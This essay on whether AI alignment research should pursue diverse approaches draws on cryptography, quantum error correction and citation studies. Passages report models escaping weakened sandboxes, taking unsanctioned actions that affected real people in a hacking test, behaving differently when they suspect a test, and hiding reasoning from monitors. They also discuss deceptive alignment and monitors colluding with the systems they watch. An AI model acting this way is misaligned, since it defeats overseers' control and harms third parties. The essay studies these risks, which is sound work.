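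On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. These weaknesses have always existed. The companies did not name the algorithms, and they said the public faces no immediate threat. NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected because they use different mathematics. Both companies plan to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years later.

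Cryptographers had developed these standards to guard against quantum computers, but they also protected against a different danger. This supports funding an alternative with different assumptions even when nobody can say how the leading approach will fail. But the alternative was useful because it was ready. NIST took eight years to produce its first post-quantum standards, so a search that began in December 2026 might not have produced a replacement until the 2030s.

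Two differences limit what alignment can learn from this record. First, a published algorithm stays the same while people attack it, whereas developers keep retraining AI models. A fix for one fault may create another. Second, many people who attack ciphers are researchers who gain by publishing, so defenders often hear of a flaw before an enemy uses it. A misaligned AI system that found a gap in its oversight would have no such reason to report it.

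### Where alignment falls on the scale

Alignment problems cover the full range from passive targets to targets that intelligently resist. Correcting a model's arithmetic is close to studying a passive target. Jailbreaks involve intelligent opponents, but those opponents are people attacking the model.

Much current alignment work belongs in the middle, because training favours any change that improves a model's score, including one that hides a fault without removing it. For example, Anthropic's training on test-like dilemmas improved a model's test scores but not its audit results. This can happen without the model intending it, just as a virus can become resistant without intending to. The history of HIV treatment suggests using several different kinds of check at once. Developers can also keep some checks out of training, so that training cannot select for models that merely pass them.

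The argument that alignment will face an intelligent opponent is about more capable systems. If such a system had goals its developers did not intend, and understood that they would change it if they knew, it would have a reason to behave well until people could no longer stop it. Dung and Mai call this deceptive alignment. Human raters would reward the good behaviour and leave the goals in place. AI systems might also collude, so that two debaters mislead their judge or a monitor covers for the system it is supposed to watch. Methods that failed independently against ordinary errors could then fail together, because one opponent would be working to defeat them all.

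Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques by asking which of seven conditions, including deception, collusion and sudden jumps in capability, could make each one fail. Three fit easily into current training: learning from human ratings, learning from AI ratings, and weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model. These three share almost all their failure conditions, so pursuing all of them may add little more protection than pursuing one.

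Debate and representation engineering, which finds and alters the internal patterns that correspond to concepts such as honesty, make a better pair. Only one of the seven conditions, dangerous generalisation from alignment training, clearly threatens both. It threatens six of the seven techniques in all, so adding more of them would not remove the risk. Nobody has yet shown that debate and representation engineering work together in a leading model.

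These are judgements about where techniques could fail, whereas Knight and Leveson counted actual failures. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it is not always consistent, so their broad grouping is more useful than any single entry in their summary table. For example, they write that systems built by iterated amplification, in which a person divides hard tasks among weaker AI systems, may deceive or collude, but in the table they mark the technique as free of both problems.

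The counterargument is that present systems mostly do not act as opponents. Many of their known failures, such as inventing facts or complying with a jailbreak, look like mistakes or the result of someone else's attack. Training also changes their behaviour, sometimes in situations unlike those in training. Dung and Mai themselves describe the evidence for deceptive alignment as tentative. If present systems are typical of later ones, researchers can keep treating most failures as faults to find and correct.

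Good behaviour cannot settle this disagreement, because a system that was successfully deceiving its developers would also behave well. Recent models often suspect that they are being tested, so their behaviour in tests is a less reliable guide to what they do elsewhere. In late 2026, most alignment work was in the middle of the scale, jailbreaks were at the far end, and nobody knew whether more capable systems would move the rest of the field there too.

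Because of this uncertainty, the most valuable alternatives would still work if the leading methods had produced a deceptive system. Dung and Mai recommend favouring techniques whose failures are least correlated with those of the leading ones, in many cases even over more reliable techniques. AI control is a candidate because it does not assume that training has given the model good goals, whereas a fourth way of training on ratings would probably fail along with the first three. Control could also fail if the system were capable enough to get round the procedures or if the AI monitors colluded with it, so its value depends on how capable a system it can contain.

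## Studying something that does not exist yet

Nobody can measure how capable the most capable system that AI control could contain would be until a system like that exists. Researchers may be unable to study something directly for three reasons: nothing like it exists, only a weaker version exists, or it exists but is too dangerous to test under realistic conditions.

| Situation | Example | Main evidence about which approach works |
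|---|---|---|
| Nothing like the object exists | Quantum computers in the early 1990s | Proofs and arguments |
| A weaker version exists | Quantum computers with a few dozen error-prone parts | Experiments on the weaker version |
| The object exists but nobody can safely test it | The meltdown of a full-size nuclear reactor | Tests of parts, simulations and past accidents |

A successful approach is harder to recognise when researchers cannot safely test it on the object it is meant for. If no version of the object exists, they cannot rank approaches by experiment. If a weaker version exists, they can, but the ranking may change as the object becomes more powerful. If the object exists but is dangerous, the most informative tests are also the most likely to do harm.

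In a 2026 hacking exercise, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and left the model's internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of the 43 runs. The institute no longer leaves internet access on by default, which makes its tests safer but less like the conditions in which people use these models.

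Carlsmith (2025) uses "dangerous inputs" in *Giving AIs safe motivations* to mean contexts where an AI system could successfully go rogue. As Yudkowsky argued, developers cannot practise on these inputs. Carlsmith's plan for controlling a system's motivations starts with getting it to follow instructions on safe inputs.

Studying something that does not exist yet gives a field reasons both for and against diversity. If nobody has evidence that the leading approach is better than the others, the field loses little by moving people off it, apart from the advantages of a larger team. But the same lack of evidence may prevent the field from making use of the alternatives. Suppose again that only one of five approaches works, and that each is equally likely to be the one. A field that pursues only one has a 20 per cent chance of having the right one. A field that pursues all five must eventually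 choose between them. If it has a test that picks the right approach 60 per cent of the time, its chance of success is 60 per cent, assuming that a fifth of the researchers can keep each approach ready for use. If no test becomes available, the field has to choose at random, and its chance is 20 per cent again.

It can therefore be worth pursuing diverse approaches before anyone can test them, as long as researchers will be able to test them before choosing among them. To measure where a field stands, an analyst could list its main claims about the object and record whether researchers have tested each one on the object itself, on a weaker version, or not at all. If the object already exists, the analyst can also count how many of the claims made before it existed turned out to be right.

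### Adam Shimi's argument

In 2021, before he ran Refine, Adam Shimi compared alignment to curing a disease that has not appeared yet. Doctors could not collect data on the disease or try drugs against it. He argued that alignment looked even more hopeless, because neither human-level AI nor the problem it would cause existed. Researchers could not test a theory against the thing it described, as scientists do, or build something, watch it fail and fix it, as engineers do. They could still experiment on the systems they had, but they would need a separate argument that the results were evidence about later ones. He concluded that alignment researchers have to borrow from as many fields as they can, because no single way of producing knowledge works reliably for alignment.

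Shimi's main example was theoretical computer science, which studies what computers can do and how much time and memory they need. Its researchers are good at drawing conclusions from unpromising material, and he matched three of their techniques to well-known alignment arguments.

One way to prove that a problem is hard is to show that an easier version is already hard. Someone who cannot run 5 kilometres cannot run a marathon. Shimi applied this to Goodhart's law, which holds that a proxy tends to diverge from the real goal when people optimise it hard. He argued that the law applies even if human values keep changing and so give the proxy no fixed goal to miss. His reasoning was that a fixed goal should be easier to hit than a moving one, so if proxies fail for fixed goals, they should fail for moving ones too. He conceded that people dispute whether the moving goal is harder.

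Another technique is to prove that a whole class of arguments cannot succeed. Complexity theorists do not know whether every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve, but they have proved that three families of proof methods cannot settle the question on their own. Shimi thinks the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that an AI system's competence does not determine its goals, has a similar use. People sometimes argue that a competent system would behave well because it would understand what its users meant. If the thesis is right, they also need to explain why the system would care what its users meant.

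The last comparison is between two results about what is typical. The simplex algorithm, a method for solving planning problems, is fast in practice though extremely slow on some inputs. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained this by showing that the slow inputs are so rare that a small random change usually turns one into a fast input. Alex Turner and colleagues proved similar theorems about AI goals, showing that in environments with certain symmetries, most rearranged versions of any goal give a system reason to seek power. Shimi added that the theorems do not show how often people would give AI systems such goals.

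All three techniques help researchers reject a bad plan or see that a problem is hard, but none can confirm that an approach works. A field that relied on them alone would probably end up with several surviving approaches and no way to choose between them.

An experimental neuroscientist who commented on the essay doubted that alignment was so unusual. Brains exist, but neuroscientists often don't know which features of them matter or which experiment to do next. They also argue about whether simple laboratory tasks reveal anything about how the brain works outside the laboratory. Shimi agreed that every science uses more methods than the textbook account describes. He suggested alignment was like trying to cure a human brain disease with access only to the brains of very distant ancestors. The neuroscientist also thought pure mathematics might be a better model than computer science. Shimi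 disagreed, because pure mathematicians study abstractions for their own sake, whereas theoretical computer scientists use them to learn about something real.

Shimi later wrote, in *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment* (2022), that nothing hampers science and engineering as much as unchecked assumptions. Sociologists who use random surveys, for example, assume that what they measure does not depend on the fine structure of people's social networks. For alignment, the corresponding assumption is that later systems will resemble present ones in the ways that matter to a method.

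By late 2026, Shimi's premise was only partly true. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes, designed three working electronic devices, and turned the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form a computer can check in 30 hours. But AI systems still fell short of people in other respects. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, Anthropic judges that model far from able to replace its researchers and engineers.

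Part of the problem now existed too, as the hacking exercise showed. Researchers can now watch a model misbehave, change its training and try again, which Shimi had thought impossible. They still cannot examine a system too capable for people to supervise. The neuroscientist's comparison therefore fits alignment better than it did in 2021. Researchers now have plenty to experiment on, and the difficulty is knowing which results matter for later systems.

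### Quantum error correction

Researchers in quantum error correction also started without the machine they wanted to protect, and they have since tested many of their early ideas. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can hold a combination of 0 and 1. Heat or stray radiation easily disturbs them. An ordinary computer can protect a bit by keeping three copies and taking a majority vote. But quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown qubit, and measuring one usually changes it, so in the early 1990s many physicists doubted that a large quantum computer could ever work.

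In 1995, Peter Shor found a way around both obstacles. His code spreads one qubit's information across nine qubits and checks only whether they agree with each other in certain ways, which reveals the errors but not the information. Andrew Steane published a seven-qubit code the next year.

Several groups then proved threshold theorems. If the error rate of each component is below a certain threshold, engineers can make errors in the whole computation as rare as they like by adding more components. Above the threshold, adding components makes things worse, because they introduce errors faster than the code can remove them. For the surface code, which arranges qubits in a grid and grew out of work by Alexei Kitaev in 1997, the relation is roughly

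`error rate of the protected qubit ≈ A × (p / p_th)^((d + 1) / 2)`

where p is the error rate of the components, p_th is the threshold, A is a constant, and d is the code's distance, which increases with the size of the grid. If p is half the threshold, going from distance 3 to 5 halves the error rate, and going from 5 to 7 halves it again. If p is twice the threshold, each step doubles it.

Early estimates of the threshold ranged from about one error in a million operations to one in ten thousand, far fewer errors than any hardware of the time could achieve. In the following decade, theorists found that the surface code could tolerate an error rate of nearly one in a hundred. A group in Santa Barbara built superconducting qubits with about that error rate in 2014. In 2023, Google reported that a distance-5 code had a slightly lower error rate than a distance-3 one, about 2.9 per cent per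 cycle compared with 3.0. Its 2024 experiment reached distance 7, using 101 qubits, and each step up in distance cut the error rate by a factor of about 2.1. This showed that the hardware's error rate was clearly below the surface code's threshold, 29 years after Shor's code.

Several ideas from the 1990s survived this test, including the threshold itself, the surface code and Shor's trick of checking for agreement without reading the information. The common assumption, used in the simplest proofs, that errors strike qubits independently held up less well. Sceptics such as the mathematician Gil Kalai argued that errors in real machines would be correlated, and Google's 2024 tests with a simpler code found bursts of correlated errors about once an hour. The surface code still worked at its present size, but the bursts could limit larger machines unless engineers find and remove their causes.

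Early quantum computers were a poor guide to which hardware would succeed. Around 2000, the leading machines used the atoms of molecules in a liquid as qubits and controlled them with radio pulses. Researchers used this method for the first error-correction experiments in 1998, and in 2001 a team at IBM used seven such qubits to factor the number 15. A funder who had backed only this method in 2001, when it performed best, would have chosen one that most researchers eventually left because its signal shrinks exponentially with the number of qubits.

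Other groups had meanwhile kept working on trapped ions, superconducting circuits, neutral atoms, photons and silicon. So many types of hardware probably survived for several reasons. Some had other uses, such as ion traps in atomic clocks, so their funding did not depend on quantum computing alone. None was best at everything. Trapped ions make few errors but work slowly, while superconducting circuits are fast but lose their information quickly. US government roadmaps in 2002 and 2004 assessed several types against shared requirements instead of picking one. Because the theorems gave each group an error rate to aim for, a group that was behind could still show that it was getting closer.

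The variety of codes was useful too, because different codes suit different machines. Steane's code works well with trapped ions, which can easily interact even when they are far apart, and a team at Honeywell ran repeated rounds of error correction with it in 2021. In 2024, IBM researchers described a code from another family that would protect 12 qubits' worth of information with 288 physical qubits, where the surface code would need nearly 3,000. The IBM code requires connections between distant qubits, which are hard to build on a chip. If engineers manage to build them, the surface code may no longer be the leading option.

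Quantum computing differs from alignment in ways that weaken this record as an argument for keeping many alignment approaches alive until someone can test them. Physicists could measure the error rate of a single qubit long before anyone built a large machine, and they had theorems connecting that rate to whether a large machine would work. Alignment researchers can measure how often a model misbehaves, but no theorem says that a low enough rate means a more capable model will be safe. Qubits also do not adapt to the codes that protect them, and the field could wait 29 years. A closer match for alignment would be a history of quantum computing in which nobody had proved the threshold theorems, so that researchers had small machines but much less reason to think that results from them would hold for large ones.

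### How far findings carry between model generations

Without such a theorem, alignment researchers have to test whether what they learn from a weaker system holds for a stronger one. They can do this often, because new models come out every few months.

Some findings do carry over to larger models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, AI agents developed training methods to reduce ten failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one the agents had used. This is encouraging for failures that researchers can already measure, since each of the ten had a public benchmark. It is weaker evidence about new generations of models, which usually differ from older ones in their data and training as well as their size.

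Behaviour can change sharply from one model to the next. Developers often run AI agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and networks they can reach. In tests with a deliberately weakened sandbox, Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside it in 39 per cent of scenarios. The figure was 3.3 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 3.1 per cent for Mythos 5.2, released in November. Pogorelec (2026) covers the release in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. O’Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) report in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* that recent Claude models still reach outside weakened sandboxes in a fifth to a third of cases, but once outside they misbehave far less often than earlier models.

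If the 39 per cent is evidence that alignment is hard, the lower figures for later models are evidence that developers can correct such faults. But the fall does not show which approach caused it, because several things may have changed between the models. Using the same methods on successive generations would identify the cause only if researchers also trained a version of each model without those methods.

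Newer models may also behave better partly because they recognise tests more often. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses audits in which an investigator examined the models' internal activity. In 43 per cent of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, a judge concluded that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice. The figures were 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 for Mythos 5.1 and 32 for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Awareness rose by 7 points between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 while the sandbox figure hardly moved, so it does not obviously explain the low rate. However, the two measurements come from different tests, and a small change in awareness could matter more in one than the other.

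Tests on one model can reveal a kind of fault without showing how serious it will become. In its risk report on the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic said the model appeared to be the best-aligned it had released, but warned that it sometimes took concerning actions to get around obstacles. Mythos 5 later took such actions at the expense of real people. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 explains that, after this and other incidents in cybersecurity tests, the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

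Different kinds of safety also do not always improve together. Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 did better than Opus 5 in long conversations about biological weapons but worse in those about surveillance and influence operations. An average across these subjects would hide the declines.

Even within one model, alignment training often generalises poorly, according to Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, who writes that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts (Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*). The success that Kutasov and colleagues reported with training on ethical advice could be an exception, which makes it a less reliable guide to what the next method will do. A method that works only in the situations its developers thought of may need redoing whenever a more capable model can get into new ones.

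Some methods may also become less useful as models improve. Developers can currently catch some misbehaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Reading the reasoning could therefore outperform inspecting a model's internal activity in tests on older models but do worse in tests on later ones.

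Developers still rely on experience with earlier generations. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) gives experience with previous models as one reason to think severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in current ones, but lists as a limitation that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, makes a similar point about tests of whether models can help with biological weapons. Each new model does slightly better than the last but stays below the danger threshold, and he doubts that this procedure would catch a sudden jump in advance.

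People who think well of present models also disagree about how much to infer from them. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, considers most current language models pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones. Both views can be right if the hard problems appear only in more capable systems. In that case, researchers could learn little from good results today about which approach to prefer later.

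Interpretability teams have nevertheless moved towards work they can test now. Lindsey says his team used to concentrate on a long-term plan to understand the mechanisms of neural networks completely, and now gives more weight to research likely to help within 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar change by Google DeepMind's team, from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems with measurable progress.

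Both teams gain faster and clearer evidence, which makes diversity among testable approaches more valuable. But if most teams choose testable approaches, few people will work on those that can't be tested until more capable systems exist. Shor and Kitaev developed their codes when no machine could run them, so the codes were ready when the hardware improved. An alignment approach that nobody can test yet could be valuable in the same way. Its supporters would need to say what evidence from a later system would show that it works, and developers would need to be able to collect that evidence before the system became too dangerous to test.

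## Maturity and size of the field

A field's paradigm maturity includes how far its researchers agree on its problems, its methods, and what evidence would show that an untested approach works. Supporters of an approach settle nothing by naming evidence that other researchers would not accept. Most fields grow as they age, so maturity and size usually rise together, and it is hard to tell which of them has changed the way a field works.

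### Before and after a paradigm

The historian Thomas Kuhn gave the word "paradigm" its modern use in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). One of his examples of a field without a paradigm is early eighteenth-century research on electricity, when there were almost as many theories as leading experimenters. Some took attraction to be basic and treated repulsion as a side effect, while others pictured electricity as a fluid running through conductors. Each school did the experiments that suited its theory and struggled to explain other results. Most researchers came to accept Franklin's theory, largely because it could explain the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge. They could then stop arguing about the basics and do more detailed experiments.

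Kuhn called this later kind of work normal science. According to *Chaining and the temporal dynamics of scientists’ publishing behaviour*, it depends on exemplars, model pieces of work on which researchers base their hypotheses. Results that do not fit the paradigm may build up until researchers replace it.

The leading approach in a field without a paradigm has little evidence behind it, so the field is more likely to need an alternative. But its competing schools judge results by different standards, so even a better approach may gain few supporters. In a field with a paradigm, researchers quickly recognise a good result of the expected kind, but few of them look for any other kind. A mature field may look more diverse than it is. For example, chemists who test a thousand molecules by the same method have many others to try if one molecule fails, but they have no alternative if the method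 itself is flawed.

### How to measure agreement

*The Temporal Structure of Scientific Consensus Formation* (Uri Shwed and Peter Bearman, 2010) measures scientists' agreement on a single question, such as whether smoking causes cancer, from the citations between papers about it. While scientists disagree, papers tend to cite others in the same camp. As they come to agree, the citation network becomes less divided into camps.

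The usual measure of such divisions is modularity, which compares the citations within camps to the number that would occur if papers cited each other at random:

`modularity = sum over all camps of (c / m − (d / 2m)²)`

Here m is the total number of citations and c is the number inside a camp. Each citation has two ends, and d is the number of ends that belong to the camp. Suppose two camps produce 100 citations, with 45 inside each camp and 10 between them. Each camp has 100 of the 200 ends, so modularity is 2 × (0.45 − 0.25), or 0.4. If there were 25 citations inside each camp and 50 between them, modularity would be zero.

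*Does bibliometric research confer legitimacy to research assessment practice?* applied this measure to work on the journal impact factor, which rates journals by how often researchers cite their articles. The modularity of this work fell from above 0.7 to below 0.4 during the 1990s and 2000s. An influential textbook appeared at about the same time, which supports the interpretation that the subject had consolidated.

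Modularity is harder to interpret for a whole field. *Mapping Interdisciplinary Fields* calculated it for two HIV/AIDS journals from 1988 to 2008, using the references that articles shared, and found that it generally rose. Yet treatment improved in those years, from a single drug that soon stopped working to combinations that usually worked, so the researchers may simply have specialised. Modularity also rises with the number of groups, even if the groups are no more hostile to each other. Two equal groups that never cite each other score 0.5, while ten score 0.9. In the HIV journals, modularity also dropped sharply after editors began labelling articles by discipline in the late 1990s, though researchers had no obvious reason to suddenly agree.

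Shared references are a more direct sign of agreement. *Bibliometric Evidence for a Hierarchy of the Sciences* compares papers published at almost the same time, in January 2012, so that none could have taken its references from another. Earlier work that it cites found more coherent citation networks in biophysics than in economics or sociology. *Measuring Paradigmaticness of Disciplines Using Text* (Eliza Evans, Charles Gomez and Daniel McFarland, 2016) uses the wording of articles to measure consensus and the pace of discovery in eight disciplines, and finds consistent differences between the natural and social sciences.

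An analyst could apply any of these measures to alignment, but would have to include the online forums where much of its early theory appeared. The measures also can't distinguish a field that has found the right approach from one whose researchers all share the same mistake.

### How the best strategy changes as more becomes known

*Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery* (Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues, 2015) examines how biomedical researchers choose what to work on. It represents knowledge as a network of molecules, with a link between any two that appear in the same article. A paper can repeat a known link, join two molecules that are already close in the network, or connect distant ones. The articles came from the Medline database and covered 1976 to 2010 (Ball, *Scientists are playing it too safe when choosing topics for investigation*).

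Rzhetsky and colleagues described researchers' strategies with five parameters, such as how strongly they prefer molecules that already have many links. They then simulated thousands of alternative strategies and counted the experiments each one needed to find a given share of the links now known.

Real researchers concentrated on well-connected molecules and their neighbours, increasingly so over the years. This was efficient early on, when many experiments had a good chance of revealing a new link, but inefficient later. Under the most efficient strategies, experiments instead became riskier and connected more distant molecules as more of the network became known.

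One reason is that failed experiments often go unpublished. *Social Connection Induces Cultural Contraction* (2018) describes mature fields where researchers repeatedly tested the same false ideas because nobody had reported the earlier failures. In an invented example of the problem, a popular part of the network has 100 possible links, of which 40 are real, and a neglected part has 100, of which 20 are real. At first, an experiment in the popular part succeeds 40 per cent of the time, so it makes sense to start there. Suppose researchers have since tested 75 of the popular part's links and found 30 real ones.

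| Where the next experiment takes place | Links that look untested | Real links among them | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular part, failures unpublished | 70 | 10 | 14% |
| Popular part, failures published | 25 | 10 | 40% |
| Neglected part | 100 | 20 | 20% |

Researchers should move to the neglected part if the failures are unpublished, but if the failures are published, they should stay at least until they have tested the last 25 links. Some of the benefit of diversity in a mature field may therefore come from not repeating others' work, and publishing failures would provide that benefit with less effort. Rzhetsky and colleagues recommend both more risk and less repetition.

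Individual researchers have reasons not to take those risks. UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015) also covers a companion study by three of the same researchers, in which scientists were six times as likely to do repeat research as to create a new link between chemicals. This ratio stayed about the same for 25 years, although new opportunities multiplied. Papers that created new links earned more citations on average, and winners of major prizes wrote more of them, but the researchers argue that these rewards do not make up for the greater risk of having nothing to publish.

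The measure of discovery is crude. Ball points out that working out how a known drug acts can be very useful without adding any link. The simulated strategies also got credit only for links that are now known, which real researchers found with cautious strategies, and not for links that only a bolder strategy would have found. This omission probably makes the bolder strategies look worse than they are, so it does not undermine the main result.

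Even the youngest areas in this study had a paradigm in Kuhn's sense, because biomedical researchers had already agreed on what a discovery was. The study compares ways of exploring a field whose structure everyone accepts. In a field without a paradigm, researchers do not know which results are closely related or which are central, and the area that looks most promising may owe its position to whoever started first. The study therefore may not support the argument that a young field like alignment should concentrate on its most promising area and diversify later.

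### What happens as fields grow

In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers from 1960 to 2014. They measured the size of each of the 241 subjects in the Web of Science database by the number of papers it produced in a year.

In larger fields, a few papers received much more of the attention. In the largest, the Gini coefficient of citations, where 0 means that every paper gets the same share and 1 means that one paper gets everything, was about 0.5. Income is about that unequal in the world's most unequal countries. Electrical and electronic engineering shows the change within one subject:

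| Papers per year | Citations to the top 0.1% of papers | Citations to the top 1% | Citations to the bottom half |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 10,000 | 1.5% | 8.6% | 43.7% |
| 50,000 | 3.5% | 11.9% | Just over 20% |
| 100,000 | 5.7% | 16.7% | Just over 20% |

The ranking of the most-cited papers also changed less in larger fields. Chu and Evans compared the ranking of each subject's 50 most-cited papers from one year to the next. The predicted correlation was 0.25 in a field with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in a field with 100,000. In the largest fields, the most-cited papers kept the same number of citations from year to year, while those just outside the top 1 per cent lost about 17 per cent a year.

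New papers became less likely to change a field's direction. To measure this, Chu and Evans used a disruption score:

`disruption = (i − j) / (i + j + k)`

Here i is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, j is the number that cite both, and k is the number that cite only the references. A positive score suggests that the paper has begun to replace the work it came from, and a negative one suggests that it developed that work further.

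| Papers per year in the field | Papers with a positive score | Papers among the most disruptive 5% of all papers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49% | 8.8% |
| 10,000 | 27% | 3.6% |
| 100,000 | 13% | 0.6% |

Chu and Evans suggest two mechanisms. Readers with too many papers to consider judge each new one by its relation to work they already know, so authors present their ideas as extensions of famous papers. New ideas also compete with each other, which Chu and Evans compare to grains falling on a sandpile. When grains fall one at a time, a single grain can set off an avalanche across the whole pile, but when they fall quickly, many small slides interfere with each other.

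Slow successes also became rare in large fields. Among papers from 1980 that ever reached the top 0.1 per cent of their field, the median predicted time to get there was nine years in a field with 1,000 papers a year and less than one year in a field with 100,000. This is bad for transient diversity, because an approach that needs several years of testing may lose its audience before the results come in. A large field can support an alternative more easily than a small one, but its researchers are less likely to notice when the alternative works.

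### Whether size or age is responsible

Small, new fields may explore several directions until they find a productive one, and then grow because their researchers have something worth building on. Maturity would then explain both the growth and the fixed list of famous papers. Chu and Evans accept in their supplementary information that they cannot rule this out directly, but they doubt that a field's first major papers could remain the best basis for exploration for decades.

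They also compared each subject with itself over time, adjusting for the year. A tenfold increase in annual papers still raised the correlation between successive rankings by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. The same pattern appeared in biochemistry and molecular biology, where size and year were only loosely related (a correlation of 0.32).

In electrical engineering, the same author's citations were about 2 percentage points more likely to go to one of the top 0.1 per cent of papers when the field was ten times larger. Experienced researchers had changed their habits too, so the effect did not come only from newcomers trained to cite the classics.

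These checks make it likely that size matters, but less than it appears to in the unadjusted figures. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 papers (two tenfold increases) would raise the correlation by 0.18 after the adjustments, while the unadjusted figures differ by 0.49. More than half of that difference therefore seems to come from the passage of time and from lasting differences between subjects.

Citations are also an imperfect guide to the variety of approaches. The most-cited paper in molecular biology came out in 1976 and has held first place every year since 1982. It describes a method for measuring small quantities of protein that biologists with different theories can use. Chu and Evans themselves say it would be hard to call molecular biology stagnant. An analyst who wants to know whether a field has converged on one approach should separate citations to tools from citations to ideas.

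Alignment is still fairly small by these standards, but it is growing quickly. A search of the main preprint server for AI research, counting each safety paper once, found 351 papers from 2021 and 3,813 from 2025. At the 2024 to 2025 growth rate, the yearly total would pass 10,000 in 2027. But alignment researchers also read general machine learning, one of the largest fields in the data, so a new alignment idea may already face the kind of competition for attention that Chu and Evans describe.

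### Whether alignment has a paradigm

The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that the field is pre-paradigmatic, and that its experts share a "fundamental confusion" and have no explicit consensus on what they are studying or how to approach it. This is a broader problem than being unable to experiment on future systems, since archaeologists cannot rerun the past either but largely agree on how to study it.

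Others who share Wentworth's view compare alignment to alchemy. Alchemists agreed on what they wanted, such as turning other metals into gold, but were deeply confused about how to get it. Alignment researchers do not fully agree even on what they want. The history of chemistry also suggests that a paradigm can be useful without being true. Eighteenth-century chemists believed that materials release a substance called phlogiston when they burn. The theory was wrong, but it gave them common problems to work on and helped lead to the discovery of oxygen.

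Alexey Guzey makes the opposite case in his 2023 essay *AI Alignment Is Turning from Alchemy Into Chemistry*. He had long thought that alignment was stuck and had no clear problems to work on. A 2022 paper by Collin Burns and colleagues changed his mind by showing that researchers can learn something about what a language model "believes" from its internal activity, without anyone labelling statements as true or false. Guzey considers evaluating systems that people do not understand to be the central problem of alignment, and he thought the paper was the first practical progress on it. He also points out that alchemy, powered flight and neural networks all failed for a long time before they worked.

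Guzey admits that he does not know whether alignment is turning into chemistry, and that the method of Burns and colleagues probably won't solve the problem. His three historical examples are all successes, so they don't show how many fields that have failed for decades go on failing. One impressive paper gives a field a paradigm only if other researchers use it as a model for their own work.

The evidence that researchers have begun to agree on methods is better. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), a study of how AI safety research treats race, used language models to classify 69,290 papers that ten AI conferences accepted from 2020 to 2025. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 94 per cent relied on automated metrics, and 72 per cent were about interpretability, alignment training or red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses).

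Alignment research on faults in present models looks like machine learning after its first contests, when researchers had an accepted way to compare methods but no common theory. It may already be mature enough for researchers to recognise a better method. They have no agreed way to compare methods for systems too capable for people to supervise. Work on those systems still resembles the study of electricity before Franklin, and lessons from mature fields apply less well to it.

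### Shifts between alignment topics

Silva's data also show a large change in what safety researchers study. Agent foundations fell from 17.6 per cent of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6 per cent in 2025, and interpretability and related work fell from 56 to 33 per cent. Work on attacking, defending or constraining models rose from 18 to 60 per cent.

The share of safety papers on agent foundations fell from 17.6 per cent in 2020 to 0.6 per cent in 2025 because the rest of the field grew. The number of papers on the topic barely changed, from 6 of 34 to about 8 of 1,282.

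The data have other weaknesses. Silva counted only papers in the main programmes of the ten conferences, which left out workshops, journals, preprints and company reports. Only 2 of the 2,182 papers are on AI control, although whole organisations work on it, so counting conference papers clearly misses some approaches. The language models were given only titles and abstracts. A second model gave the same answer as the first 85 per cent of the time on whether safety or ethics was important enough to a paper for it to count, but much of that agreement could be chance.

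A separate dataset of 323 events in the history of AI safety, including new organisations, grants and important papers, shows a similar shift. Foundations and strategy, which includes philosophy, forecasting and agent foundations, fell from 67 per cent of events in 2005–2013 (6 of 9) to 6 per cent in 2024–2026 (about 5 of 82, excluding grants and other funding). But the earlier period contains very few events, and the counts also depend on how thoroughly the compiler searched. He documented recent years in much more detail.

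Staff numbers in agent foundations have fallen. A September 2025 list of safety organisations has three active ones in this area, with 8 people between them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had about 10 people in the area, moved from technical research to communications and policy in 2024. The approach therefore lost more than half of its staff on the list, a decline that neither set of percentages could show.

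The benefits of diversity usually depend more on how many people still work on an approach than on their share of the field. Eight people can keep an approach going whether the rest of the field has 50 members or 5,000. The reason for a decline also matters, because transient diversity requires a fair test of each approach before the field converges. Agent foundations' share fell mostly because new researchers arrived to work on language models, and nobody had tested the approach on the systems it was meant for. Its falling share is therefore not evidence that it was a poor approach, though it may have been one.

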